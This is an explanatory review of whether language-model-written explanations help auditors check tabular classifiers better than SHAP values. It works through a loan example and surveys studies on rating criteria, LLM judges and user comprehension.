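# Do written explanations from language models help people audit decisions on tabular data better than SHAP values?

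## What are SHAP values and written explanations, and what does an auditor do with them?

Tabular data is information in rows and columns. In a bank's table of loan applications, each row is one applicant and each column, or feature, is one fact about the applicants, such as income or the length of the loan. A classifier is a program that assigns each row to a category, such as "likely to repay" or "likely to default". Engineers train a classifier by running an algorithm over thousands of past rows with known outcomes until the classifier's outputs fit those outcomes. Most classifiers output a probability, such as the probability of default, and the bank refuses the loan if that probability is above a threshold it has chosen.

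It is hard to find out why such a program issued a particular refusal. Lundberg and Lee (2017) noted in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate classifiers, such as large collections of decision trees, are often hard for even experts to interpret. An explanation of a single prediction is an attempt to give the reason for the result on one row. It can be a set of numbers, most commonly from SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, or a paragraph from a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

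The reader of an explanation may be the applicant or an auditor, someone who checks the classifier's decisions for errors, unjustified reasons or faulty data. Applicants mostly want to know what happened and what they can do about it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and that its Article 86 gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in such a decision. An auditor needs to discover when something went wrong, which is harder for an explanation to support, and SHAP values and written explanations may not be equally good at it.

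### The Shapley formula and a loan

SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The name comes from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1951 proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine the players joining the team one at a time. Note how much the winnings rise when a given player joins, repeat this for every possible order of joining, and take the average. In SHAP the players are the features and the winnings are the classifier's output. The SHAP value of feature *i* is

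$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The symbols mean the following.

- *F* is the set of all features, and |*F*| is how many there are.
- *S* is a group of features that does not include *i*. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- *v*(*S*) is the output to expect from the classifier when only the features in *S* are known, averaging over what the others might be.
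- The square bracket is the change in that expected output when *i* becomes known as well.
- The fraction is a weight. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1), and the fraction as a whole is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a classifier uses only two features, the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year and the applicant's postcode. The bank refuses a loan when the predicted risk of default is 0.50 or more. One applicant missed three payments. If neither feature is known, the predicted risk is 0.30, the average over all applicants. It is 0.46 if only the missed payments are known and 0.40 if only the postcode is known. With both known, it is 0.62, so the bank refuses the loan.

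Two features can come in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half.

| Order | Missed payments add | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16 | 0.62 − 0.46 = 0.16 |
| Postcode first | 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The averaging matters because the two features interact. Separately, they raise the risk by 0.16 and 0.10, a total of 0.26, but together they raise it by 0.32. The extra 0.06 comes from the interaction, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between the two features.

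The two SHAP values add up to exactly the rise from the average to this applicant's prediction: 0.30 + 0.19 + 0.13 = 0.62. This holds for any number of features. If φ₀ is the baseline (here 0.30) and *f*(*x*) is the output for row *x*, then

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also proved that only one way of dividing up the output has it along with two other properties: a feature absent from the input gets zero, and a feature's SHAP value does not fall when the classifier changes to depend on that feature more. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation, since with 20 features there are 524,288 groups *S* to go through for each one. In practice, software samples some of the groups or, for decision trees, uses a faster method called TreeSHAP.

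### What the numbers leave open

SHAP values are measured from the baseline. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that they therefore explain why the model gave this output rather than the average output. For the loan, they explain why the predicted risk is 0.62 rather than 0.30, and a different reference group of applicants would give a different baseline. An auditor more likely wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, which means why the predicted risk was 0.62 rather than under 0.50. The SHAP values don't explain that directly, but in this case the figures used to calculate them do. With the postcode unknown, the predicted risk is 0.46, and the applicant would have got the loan.

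SHAP values also don't show what causes an outcome. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, simulates a company that predicts which subscribers will renew. According to the SHAP values, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. This was because the simulated customers who needed the product used it more, ran into more bugs and were more likely to report them. Reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made renewal less likely. Bug reports were therefore useful for predicting renewal, but adding bugs would not help the company keep customers. Similarly, a SHAP value of 0.13 for postcode does not mean that living there causes anyone to default.

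SHAP values also don't guarantee which way to change a feature to raise or lower a classifier's output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a single feature, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of zero and a variance of one across the population. Someone with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2 against an average of 0, so the SHAP value is +2. If they want a higher score, they might see the large positive value for their above-average *x* and try to raise *x* further. But 2 is already the maximum, so any change to *x* lowers the score.

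SHAP values also don't show whether a decision is fair. In many cities postcode tracks ethnicity, and lenders have used it to exclude whole neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. If the bank keeps ethnicity out of the classifier, as the law often requires, ethnicity has no SHAP value. The auditor sees 0.13 next to "postcode" and has to know from another source who lives there and whether a lender may use postcode in its decisions.

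The postcode's 0.13 also depends on which columns the bank includes in its table. Kumar and colleagues work out how a redundant column changes SHAP values, and their formulas apply to the loan. Say the bank adds a column for the nearest branch, and postcode and branch each fully determine the other. The predictions and the total of 0.32 stay the same, but missed payments now get 0.20, while postcode and branch get 0.06 each. Postcode has lost more than half of its apparent importance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that two fairness audits of the same classifier could produce different numbers.

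Finally, the SHAP values don show whether the refusal was right. They add up to the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the bank had made the loan anyway and the applicant had repaid it on time, the values would still be 0.19 and 0.13.

### Three kinds of written explanation

Language models can write about a prediction using very different information, but the resulting explanations may look alike.

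A SHAP narrative starts from the prediction and its SHAP values, and the language model has only to put them into words. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, pass each feature to GPT-4o as a name, a value and a contribution. In their house-price example the entry for living area, with 2,090 square feet and a contribution of 16,382.07, turns into a statement that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. Zytek explained the reasoning in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*: a language model that handles only the wording has fewer chances to introduce inaccuracies. For the loan, a SHAP narrative could read:

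> This applicant's predicted risk of default is 62%, compared with an average of 30%. Three missed payments in the past year account for 19 percentage points of the difference, and the applicant's postcode accounts for the other 13.

A written explanation can easily cover two features, but real tables have dozens, so designers of these systems usually shorten the list. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the value and SHAP value of every feature, but told it to cover only the most important ones, in at most eight sentences. They asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the classifier could have made its prediction. Their prompt also stated whether the prediction was correct, which an auditor is still trying to find out.

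Van den Bulck and colleagues cut SHAP values earlier in the process. Their prompt lists the applicant's value for each feature, along with typical values among accepted applicants, but it includes SHAP values for only the top three features. The classifier for their German credit data uses 17 features, so the prompt contains no information about how the classifier used the other 14. Anything the language model writes about how those 14 affected the decision is guesswork, mixed into a text that is otherwise based on SHAP values. A postcode whose SHAP value had shrunk from 0.13 to 0.06 because of a redundant column could easily be among the 14.

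Ungrounded text is guesswork from beginning to end. The language model gets the row and the prediction, perhaps with a description of each column, and nothing about how the classifier works. Martens and colleagues call these texts "LLMstories" and used them as a point of comparison. The language model can only fall back on what it has picked up in training about why lenders turn people down. For the loan it could produce this:

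> This applicant has missed three payments in the past year, which suggests difficulty keeping up with existing debts. Lenders regard recent payment history as one of the best guides to future repayment. One would expect a high predicted risk from this record.

The written explanation does not mention the postcode, without which the predicted risk would have been 0.46 and the bank would have approved the loan. An auditor who had only this text would probably close the file, because it is easier to read than the SHAP narrative above, gives a reason most people would accept, and does not hint that anything is missing. Every sentence in it may well be true. An auditor with the two SHAP values could not miss that one of them belongs to the postcode. If the language model had mentioned the postcode, it would have been by luck, because it could not determine whether the classifier used it.

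A self-explanation comes from a language model that made the prediction itself. There is no separate classifier. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave three small open models the details of loans from the lending platform LendingClub, 21 features each, and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full plus a brief explanation. If the bank in the example replaced its classifier with a language model, the answer might be:

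> The estimated probability of default is 0.62. The three missed payments affected the estimate most because they suggest trouble with existing debts. The postcode had only a small effect.

The last sentence is a claim about how the language model arrived at 0.62, and it isn't necessarily true just because the same model wrote it. AlMarri and colleagues treat such sentences as unverified rationales and check them against SHAP values, which an auditor can compute for a language model as for any other classifier. They estimate that this takes about 440 runs of the model for a single loan. A cruder check is to change the postcode, run the model again and see how much the 0.62 changes.

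Ungrounded text and self-explanation are easy to confuse because the same chatbot can write both from the same row. If the chatbot also produced the probability, its reasons are a self-explanation and could in principle accurately report how it did so. If the bank's decision trees produced the probability, the chatbot's reasons are ungrounded text, because it played no part in the prediction.

### Three things an auditor looks for

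An auditor may be trying to find a wrong decision, such as a bank refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, or lending to someone who then defaulted. Wrong refusals are hard to confirm because an applicant who is refused a loan can't show whether they would have repaid it. Researchers get around this by using past cases with known outcomes. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), people judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct, as a fraud analyst would, sometimes with SHAP explanations and sometimes without. To do this well, a person needs a reason to disagree with the classifier, such as a fact that is missing from the table or a better sense of how much weight a fact deserves.

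Looking for an unjustified reason is a different task, because a correct decision can still rest on something that should not count. Suppose the applicant in the example gets a loan elsewhere and defaults within a year. The refusal was correct, even though the postcode tipped it over the threshold. A classifier can also weigh only legitimate features, in a sensible way, and still be wrong about a particular person. For this task the auditor has to know what the classifier relied on, so the most harmful flaw in a written explanation is leaving out a feature. The auditor also needs a standard for what counts as a good reason, which may come from the law, the bank's policy or knowledge of the field. Kumar and colleagues list related questions that data scientists bring to an explanation, including whether the classifier relies on a spurious correlation and whether it has inappropriate biases.

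Their list also includes faulty data, meaning an error somewhere in the processing of a feature. For example, the three missed payments may belong to another customer with the same name. The classifier then handles the row correctly, and the SHAP value of 0.19 correctly describes the effect of the false entry. A SHAP narrative would repeat the false entry as fact. The auditor has to check the original documents to find the error, but the explanation can still help by showing which entries mattered enough to check.

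A single row is not much use for finding a fault that affects a whole column. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, another article in the software's documentation, uses a simulation of 10,000 loan applicants in which men and women are equally likely to default. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the classifier predicts a higher risk for women, and comparing the two groups' average SHAP values shows that the gap comes from the income column. But according to the article, the SHAP values would look the same if women really did earn less, so an auditor has to know how the bank collected its income figures to tell a reporting error from a real difference.

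In a worse case from the same simulation, the fault is in the outcomes used for training, where some defaults by women go unrecorded. The SHAP values show no difference between men and women, because none of the four features is much related to sex and so the classifier cannot pick up the error. When the simulation adds a fifth feature, a score for purchases of a certain brand, a gap appears because the score happens to be correlated with sex. The SHAP values attribute the gap to the brand score. An auditor relying on them would therefore examine the brand scores, which are correct, instead of the default records.

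### Four things a study can measure

Whether written explanations work depends on what researchers measure. Ratings are the simplest measure to collect. Martens and colleagues asked people whether a story was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. Participants also rated on a five-point scale whether the stories were easy to interpret, whether they felt more confident and faster with them, and whether they would like to use them. Language models can also give ratings, as in the *Explingo* system, whose second component, the Grader, uses a language model to score each narrative for accuracy, completeness and fluency. A language model that takes the place of a human rater or participant is called an LLM judge.

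Whether people prefer an explanation depends on what they compare it with. They can rate a text highly on its own and still prefer a bar chart when they see both. In a survey about misclassified images, Martens and colleagues had people write their own explanation of the error and then say whether they found it more or less convincing than the language model's. We can learn little from that comparison about whether people would prefer the model's text to SHAP values.

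Comprehension means answering questions about the classifier correctly. In their credit survey, Martens and colleagues showed each participant some SHAP plots and some narratives, and asked which one-sentence summary best described the reasons for an assessment, or how the decision would probably change if two features went up or down. The second kind of question tests simulatability, the ability to predict the classifier's behaviour. Unlike ratings, both kinds of question have correct answers, but someone can know what the classifier does without noticing that it is wrong. In an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Kumar and colleagues quote, participants who could see the inner workings of a simple model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it made a sizable mistake. The experimenters suspected information overload.

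An auditor's employer cares about success at the audit task. To measure it, researchers give participants cases with faults that only the researchers know about, then count how many faults participants find and how often they raise a false alarm. A related measure is reliance, which is how often people follow the classifier. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance. An explanation that makes people follow the classifier more often, whether it is right or wrong, will raise their accuracy on its correct decisions but make them worse at auditing. Some studies add a placebo explanation, a text with no information about the case, to test whether an effect comes from the explanation's content or from the mere presence of text.

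*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's quality, meaning properties of the text such as plausibility and coherence, from its usefulness, meaning its effect on people's decisions. The paper counts simulatability, the ability to predict what a model will do, as usefulness, which seems too generous for auditing. But in the task it calls forward simulatability, an LLM judge sees a forecast of a household's electricity use and estimates how large the forecast's error is. That is much closer to finding a wrong decision than to predicting the model's output.

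A question that sounds like an audit needs the same care. Martens and colleagues asked participants in their credit survey to imagine they were bank employees and decide on the loan after seeing the explanation. They measured whether the participant's decision agreed with the classifier's, so a participant who spotted a wrong refusal and approved the loan would count as wrong.

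## What do ratings of reasonableness, relevance, clarity and comprehensiveness measure?

A rating is an opinion that can't be checked against an answer key. Its meaning depends on how the researchers word the question and what the rater can see. Researchers use many names for their criteria, but many of the criteria overlap with reasonableness, relevance, clarity and comprehensiveness.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has a rubric that touches on all four qualities. Annotators use it to score, from 1 to 7, written explanations of how a classifier labelled a piece of writing. "Coverage" means that the explanation misses no important point that contributed to the label. "Non-redundancy" means that it contains nothing repeated or irrelevant, but the same score also covers whether it is reasonable according to common sense. A third score covers grammar,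 readability and clarity. Because the non-redundancy score combines relevance with reasonableness, an explanation with a sensible but irrelevant sentence could get the same mark as one with a relevant but absurd sentence.

### The four criteria and the loan

Clarity is the easiest to judge, because the rater needs only the text. The SHAP narrative, the ungrounded text and the self-explanation about the refused loan would all score well. Leaving out the postcode may even raise the ungrounded text's score slightly, since it has one less thing to explain.

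Reasonableness is harder to rate. Anyone can see that missed payments are a sensible reason to expect a default, but judging the postcode takes some knowledge of lending and the law. A rater who objects to the postcode will probably mark the SHAP narrative below the ungrounded text, which mentions only the missed payments. Yet the SHAP narrative is accurate, and the fault lies in the classifier. An auditor is looking for unreasonable reasons, so the less useful text for an audit would get the higher rating.

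Relevance can mean relevance to the loan or to the prediction. The postcode is arguably irrelevant to whether this person should get a loan, but it accounts for 13 percentage points of the predicted risk. The ungrounded text's remark about how lenders regard payment history is relevant to loans in general. It also happens to fit this classifier, but a rater could only know that from the SHAP values. If "relevant" isn't defined, raters will presumably use whichever meaning occurs to them first.

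Comprehensiveness matters most to an auditor but is the hardest quality for a rater to judge from the text. Even a rater who can see the applicant's row and notices that the ungrounded explanation omits the postcode cannot tell whether the classifier used the postcode. The rubric in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* has the same problem. It defines coverage by what contributed to the label but reserves the lowest marks for explanations that miss the most critical points in the input. Because annotators can see only the input and not how the classifier used it, they are likely to score an explanation against what they think should have mattered.

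*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) adapted an existing questionnaire by removing two statements. One was that the explanation includes only the most relevant variables, which nobody can judge without knowing which variables the explanation left out.

Other studies avoid the problem through their choice of criteria. *TLRD* (2026) presents a method for training language models to make predictions from tables and give reasons, so its texts are self-explanations. Five annotators, all with at least a master's-level background in computer science, rated the texts for 100 rows from each of four datasets. They used a five-point scale for understandability, usefulness for decisions and structure. On the Adult dataset, a standard table of census records, the training raised understandability from 3.7 to 4.3, usefulness from 3.0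 to 4.4 and structure from 3.2 to 4.8. The largest gain was in structure, which a rater can assess without knowing how the model reached its prediction. A text could score 5 on all three criteria even if the reasons it gives played no part in the prediction.

### How researchers collect ratings

People usually give these ratings on a Likert scale, an ordered set of options that might run from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Researchers often word some statements negatively and reverse those scores afterwards, which helps to catch people who agree with everything. But two people with the same opinion may choose different numbers, and fluent texts tend to get similarly high scores, which makes differences between them hard to see.

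In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two explanations and picks one. This avoids the problem that some raters score more strictly than others, but it does not show how much better the chosen explanation was or whether both were bad. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, participants scored some explanations individually on a scale and, for others, chose the more understandable of two shown in random order.

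It also leaves the reason for the choice unknown. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) tries to recover the reason by having three annotators score each text on separate attributes. It then trains a model to relate those scores to the preferred text and uses SHAP values to estimate how much each attribute mattered.

Blinding, or hiding from raters which method produced an explanation, works when both explanations are paragraphs, such as a SHAP narrative and an ungrounded text, but not when one is a paragraph and the other a bar chart. Raters will recognise each format at once, and if they already find SHAP plots intimidating or distrust chatbots, that may affect their ratings.

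Researchers also check whether raters agree with each other. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement among the raters and *D*ₑ is the disagreement to expect if they had scored at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By convention, 0.667 is enough for tentative conclusions.

Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, used most of these precautions. Their system, MARICL, has language models study the cases that a predictive model gets most wrong, then write a formula to correct it and an explanation in words. Three LLM judges from different companies scored 200 formulas and explanations from MARICL and four other methods, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges did not know which method had produced which item, and each saw the items in a different order. Agreement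 between the judges, measured by alpha, was 0.71 for readability, 0.68 for whether an item named a specific kind of relationship, 0.63 for plausibility in the field concerned and 0.61 for whether a practitioner could act on the item. Agreement was slightly lower for the last two, which required knowledge from outside the text.

High agreement does not make ratings correct. Ten people who read the ungrounded text about the loan could all give it full marks for comprehensiveness even though it leaves out the postcode. Alpha measures only their agreement, so it would not reveal the omission.

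### Why a list of numbers scores low

SHAP values are at a disadvantage when rated on criteria written for prose. A list such as "Missed payments 0.19, postcode 0.13" has no grammar for a rater to assess and no argument to find reasonable. It is also unclear to readers who don't already know that the figures are changes in predicted risk from an average of 0.30. If a classifier uses 17 features and most have SHAP values near zero, a rater may mark most of the full list as irrelevant, but cutting it to three features makes it less comprehensive.

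The complete list of SHAP values is fully comprehensive in one sense, because the values add up to the whole difference between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction. A written explanation isn't guaranteed to account for all of that difference. But raters who take "comprehensive" to mean "tells me why" won't rate the list higher for this.

Some rating questions apply only to written explanations. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) had users rate a SHAP plot alone, the plot with generic text, and the plot with text adapted to the reader's background. Laypeople reported understanding more with each addition. However, some of the survey's statements were about the explanatory text, so the researchers entered "not applicable" for the plot alone, and those statements can't be used to compare it with the other two versions.

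People do find SHAP plots hard to read, so the questions alone don't explain the low scores. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under EU data protection law, one participant called the SHAP plot "too difficult for me" and another preferred written text. But participants also thought customers might be able to contest a decision using SHAP values they didn't understand, because they would know where to inquire further. An auditor could use SHAP values in the same way, and a clarity rating would not measure that.

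*CHiRPE* (2026) helps separate the effect of prose from the effect of choosing better features to explain. Its classifier reads clinical text instead of tables, and five clinicians rated seven ways of presenting its SHAP values on a seven-point scale. On how well the format matched their own way of understanding symptoms, plots of individual words averaged 2.0, bar charts that grouped the values by symptom averaged 4.2, a single narrative averaged 5.8, and a graph with a narrative averaged 6.0. More than half of the improvement from word plots to the single narrative came from replacing words with symptoms, which required no prose. Five clinicians are too few to rank the best formats, but the result suggests that SHAP's poor ratings partly reflect a poor choice of features. Tables can have the same problem if their columns have names like "s5".

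The gap can also come from extra information. NEURON is a system that predicts whether patients in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) report that its written explanations scored 0.807 overall on what they call human-aligned metrics, compared with 0.558 for SHAP. The label describes what the metrics are supposed to capture and does not mean that doctors gave the scores, so 0.807 should not be quoted as clinicians' judgment.

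The comparison is also uneven because the narrative draws on information that the SHAP plot lacks. NEURON starts from a table of 18 features, such as age, heart rate and urine output, and adds features derived from a standard medical vocabulary. The language model that writes the explanation gets the SHAP values, the patient's clinical notes and a hand-made collection of medical knowledge, including which levels of a measurement are dangerous. Its narrative should therefore score higher than a SHAP plot, whether or not prose is a better format. A fairer comparison would use a plot with the same notes attached.

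For an audit, the notes could help or mislead. They may contain a fact missing from the table that a person needs to overrule a wrong prediction. But the notes were not an input to the classifier. If the narrative mentions a detail from them next to the SHAP values, a reader could easily think it influenced the prediction. A rater may well find the narrative more comprehensive because that detail gives a fuller picture of the patient.

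### 660 texts, with and without SHAP values

The cleanest way to test whether ratings reflect grounding in SHAP values is to have a language model write explanations with and without those values in its prompt, then have judges score both sets. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use.

They built four forecasting models and chose three weeks from the test period. For each forecast, they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B to explain it to a non-technical reader, using up to eight styles of prompt. Some prompts included SHAP values. Others included values from LIME, which also gives each feature a number but calculates it by fitting a simple linear model to predictions for similar cases. The rest had only the prediction, the feature values and figures on the model's general accuracy, so the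 resulting texts had essentially no basis for explaining how the model reached its forecast. This produced 660 texts of at most 200 words each.

Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each text from 1 to 5 using a method called G-Eval. The judge assigns a probability to each possible score, and the result is the average weighted by those probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot P(i)$$

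A judge that puts 60% probability on a score of 4 and 40% on a 5 gives 4.4. The table shows the average scores by prompt content and by the language model that wrote the text.

| | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither SHAP nor LIME | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |
| With SHAP values | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
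| With LIME values | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| Written by Llama-3-8B | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.39 | 3.99 | 3.90 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 4.73 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 4.71 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.78 | 4.66 |

SHAP values raised the average score by 0.04, while switching from Llama to DeepSeek raised it by 0.76. SHAP and LIME made a statistically significant difference only to scores for relevance to experts, where they accounted for about 2% of the variation and the choice of language model accounted for about 50%. No experts took part in this scoring; the same two language models applied an "expert" rubric about technical soundness.

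The accuracy ratings did not catch the ungrounded texts because the rubric covers whether a text correctly reports the SHAP or LIME values in the prompt, and an ungrounded text has no such values to misreport. Lukassen and colleagues write in their discussion that accuracy measures how well the text represents the information provided. By that standard, the ungrounded text about the loan is accurate, because the applicant did miss three payments.

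Helpfulness comes closest to an auditor's needs, since its rubric covers whether readers can tell how far to trust the forecast. Texts with SHAP values scored slightly lower on helpfulness than texts without them, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. Forecast quality also made only a modest difference to scores. Texts about the best model, a set of decision trees with an error of about 4% in the chosen weeks, averaged 4.38, while texts about the worst, a small neural network with an error of about 36%, averaged 4.19.

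These figures should be treated with some caution. The 660 texts describe only 12 forecasts, all for one household. DeepSeek-R1 was both a writer and a judge, and language models tend to favour their own output, so its lead may be inflated. This should matter less when comparing prompts with and without SHAP values, because the same three models wrote texts for both. The choice of household electricity as the subject may matter more. Lukassen and colleagues chose it partly because everyone knows that people use more of it in winter, so a language model can guess the reasons behind a forecast and often be right. If a classifier relied on something nobody would guess, a grounded text and an ungrounded one would differ more. The grounded one might still not get better ratings, because a rater might find the unexpected reason unreasonable.

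Still, the study shows that a text can lose all its information about how the model works with hardly any effect on its ratings. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that a text is based on how the model works. Lukassen and colleagues also say that they measured the quality of the texts and did not test whether people make better decisions with the better ones. They took up that question in *Quality Without Usefulness*.

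Raters can detect false explanations if they have something to compare them with. Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the feature names in a table of chemical experiments before giving it to MARICL, so a column labelled as one reagent might hold the amounts of another. In one typical run, MARICL described the same two reagents as working together as it had with the correct labels, although the columns now held different substances. LLM judges scored ten of these explanations at 4.2 for readability, against 4.3 for the normal ones, but the plausibility score fell from 3.9 to 2.4. In a larger set of 100, each LLM judge flagged between 55 and 69 as inconsistent with the true features, and two human raters flagged 80. Raters need to know the true features to make that comparison, so for the loan they would need the SHAP values along with the text. Even that might not be enough, since each LLM judge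 failed to flag at least 31 of the 100 explanations.

### Can a language model replace the human rater?

Human raters are slow and expensive, and much of the evidence above already comes from LLM judges. Early results on whether LLMs can replace human raters were mixed. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) repeated an earlier user study with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but some matched people more closely than others.

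*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared how GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and people rated LIME explanations, explanations based on similar cases, and predictions with no explanation. The language models' scores for completeness differed significantly from people's in all three conditions, and scores for satisfaction and usefulness also varied between judges. The paper concludes that language models are not ready to replace people. Both models are now well out of date, so these results are weaker evidence about current models.

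*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger test. It used GPT-5.4 to rate SHAP, LIME and three other kinds of explanation for models trained on tabular data, including tables of tumour measurements, telephone customers and Californian house prices. GPT-5.4 made 17,252 evaluations, each scoring eight criteria from 1 to 7. When the explanations contained only text, clarity averaged 5.70. A criterion close to comprehensiveness, whether the explanation gave enough information to understand or judge the prediction, averaged 4.09. The lowest averages were 3.03 for revealing the model's inner workings and 2.89 for helping the reader take the right next step.

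To validate GPT-5.4 as a judge, the researchers recruited 48 people online to rate explanations of a single customer's predicted behaviour. Four of the explanations were text only, which gives 32 pairs of average scores across the eight criteria. The rank correlation between people's scores and GPT-5.4's was 0.69, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

The correlation across all 32 pairs mixes agreement about which criteria score higher with agreement about which explanations are better. If people and GPT-5.4 both give higher scores for clarity than for revealing inner workings, the correlation can be high even if they disagree about which explanation is clearest. Within single criteria, the correlation was 1.00 for simplicity, 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for helping with the next step, where GPT-5.4 nearly reversed people's order.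 Each of these correlations rests on only four explanations, and two random orderings of four things match perfectly one time in 24, so neither the 1.00 nor the −0.89 is strong evidence. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these patterns exploratory and say that LLM ratings are no direct substitute for human ones.

The ratings also depend on which model gives them. The researchers repeated the 9,988 text-only evaluations with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. Ratings of how understandable an explanation was overall had a correlation of 0.67 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, but only 0.18 between GPT-5.4 and Mistral and −0.02 between Claude and Mistral. A study that used Mistral as the judge could have reached different conclusions about which explanations people can follow.

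The faithfulness scores are the most doubtful. GPT-5.4 rated SHAP highest and LIME lowest, 2.23 points apart, and the type of explanation accounted for about 87% of the variation in scores. But GPT-5.4 never had access to the classifiers. Its prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, listed some of the case's feature values and gave the explanation. The paper also reports a direct test of SHAP and LIME, which removed the features that an explanation ranked as most important and measured how much the output changed. For classifiers, the results had no correlation with GPT-5.4's faithfulness scores (−0.004). The scores did correlate with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input, but the paper notes that this may just reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. GPT-5.4 was most likely rating SHAP's reputation, so an auditor would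 learn little from its score about whether a particular set of SHAP values is faithful.

*XAI-Arena* also compared formats, and text with a plot scored higher than text alone on all eight criteria. The "text" for SHAP was a standardised list of features and their values, with no narrative, so the result shows that GPT-5.4 rated a list with a chart above a list alone. It doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would rate either against a written paragraph. LLM judges are known to favour longer answers, and this bias may partly explain the higher scores if it extends to added plots.

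Even if an LLM judge imitated human raters perfectly, its ratings would be a poor measure of what people have understood, because human ratings are a poor measure too. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people rated explanations of a classifier's predictions and then predicted what it would do when the researchers changed the input. For tabular data, the estimated effect of a rating of 5 instead of 4 was between a 2.6-point fall and a 5.3-point rise in the percentage of correct predictions, so people may not have predicted any better after explanations they rated more highly.

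## Do people prefer the text, and do they understand more from it?

Martens and colleagues found that laypeople called SHAP narratives convincing more than 90% of the time. This often-cited figure doesn't show that laypeople prefer the narratives to SHAP values, because they never saw any SHAP values in the study.

The figure comes from one of four surveys about what the paper calls XAIstories, texts that GPT-4 wrote to explain a classifier's predictions.

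| Survey | Who answered | What they saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 laypeople | Misclassified photographs, with their own explanation and GPT-4's | 75.4% found GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own |
| 2 | 66 laypeople | A row, a prediction and a SHAP narrative | They found the narrative convincing 93.2% of the time |
| 3 | 36 data scientists | The same, plus the SHAP values and a SHAP plot | They found the narrative convincing 77.8% of the time |
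| 4 | 68 laypeople | Four SHAP narratives and four SHAP plots about loan applicants | They answered more questions correctly with narratives |

### What the 93% measured

In the second survey, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each read two narratives. In one example, a classifier had predicted that a student would fail mathematics. Respondents saw some of the student's details, the prediction, confirmation that the student did fail, and GPT-4's narrative, which gave likely reasons such as past failures, frequent absences and an active social life. They then answered yes or no to whether the narrative was a convincing interpretation of the prediction.

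That test is easy to pass, because the reader already knows that the student failed and anybody would accept the reasons given. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises the result as people finding the narratives more convincing than the SHAP explanations alone, but the respondents had no way to make that comparison. Two of the statements they rated afterwards have the same problem. For example, 87.5% agreed that they understood the prediction faster with the narratives than without them, although they had never tried to understand a prediction without a narrative.

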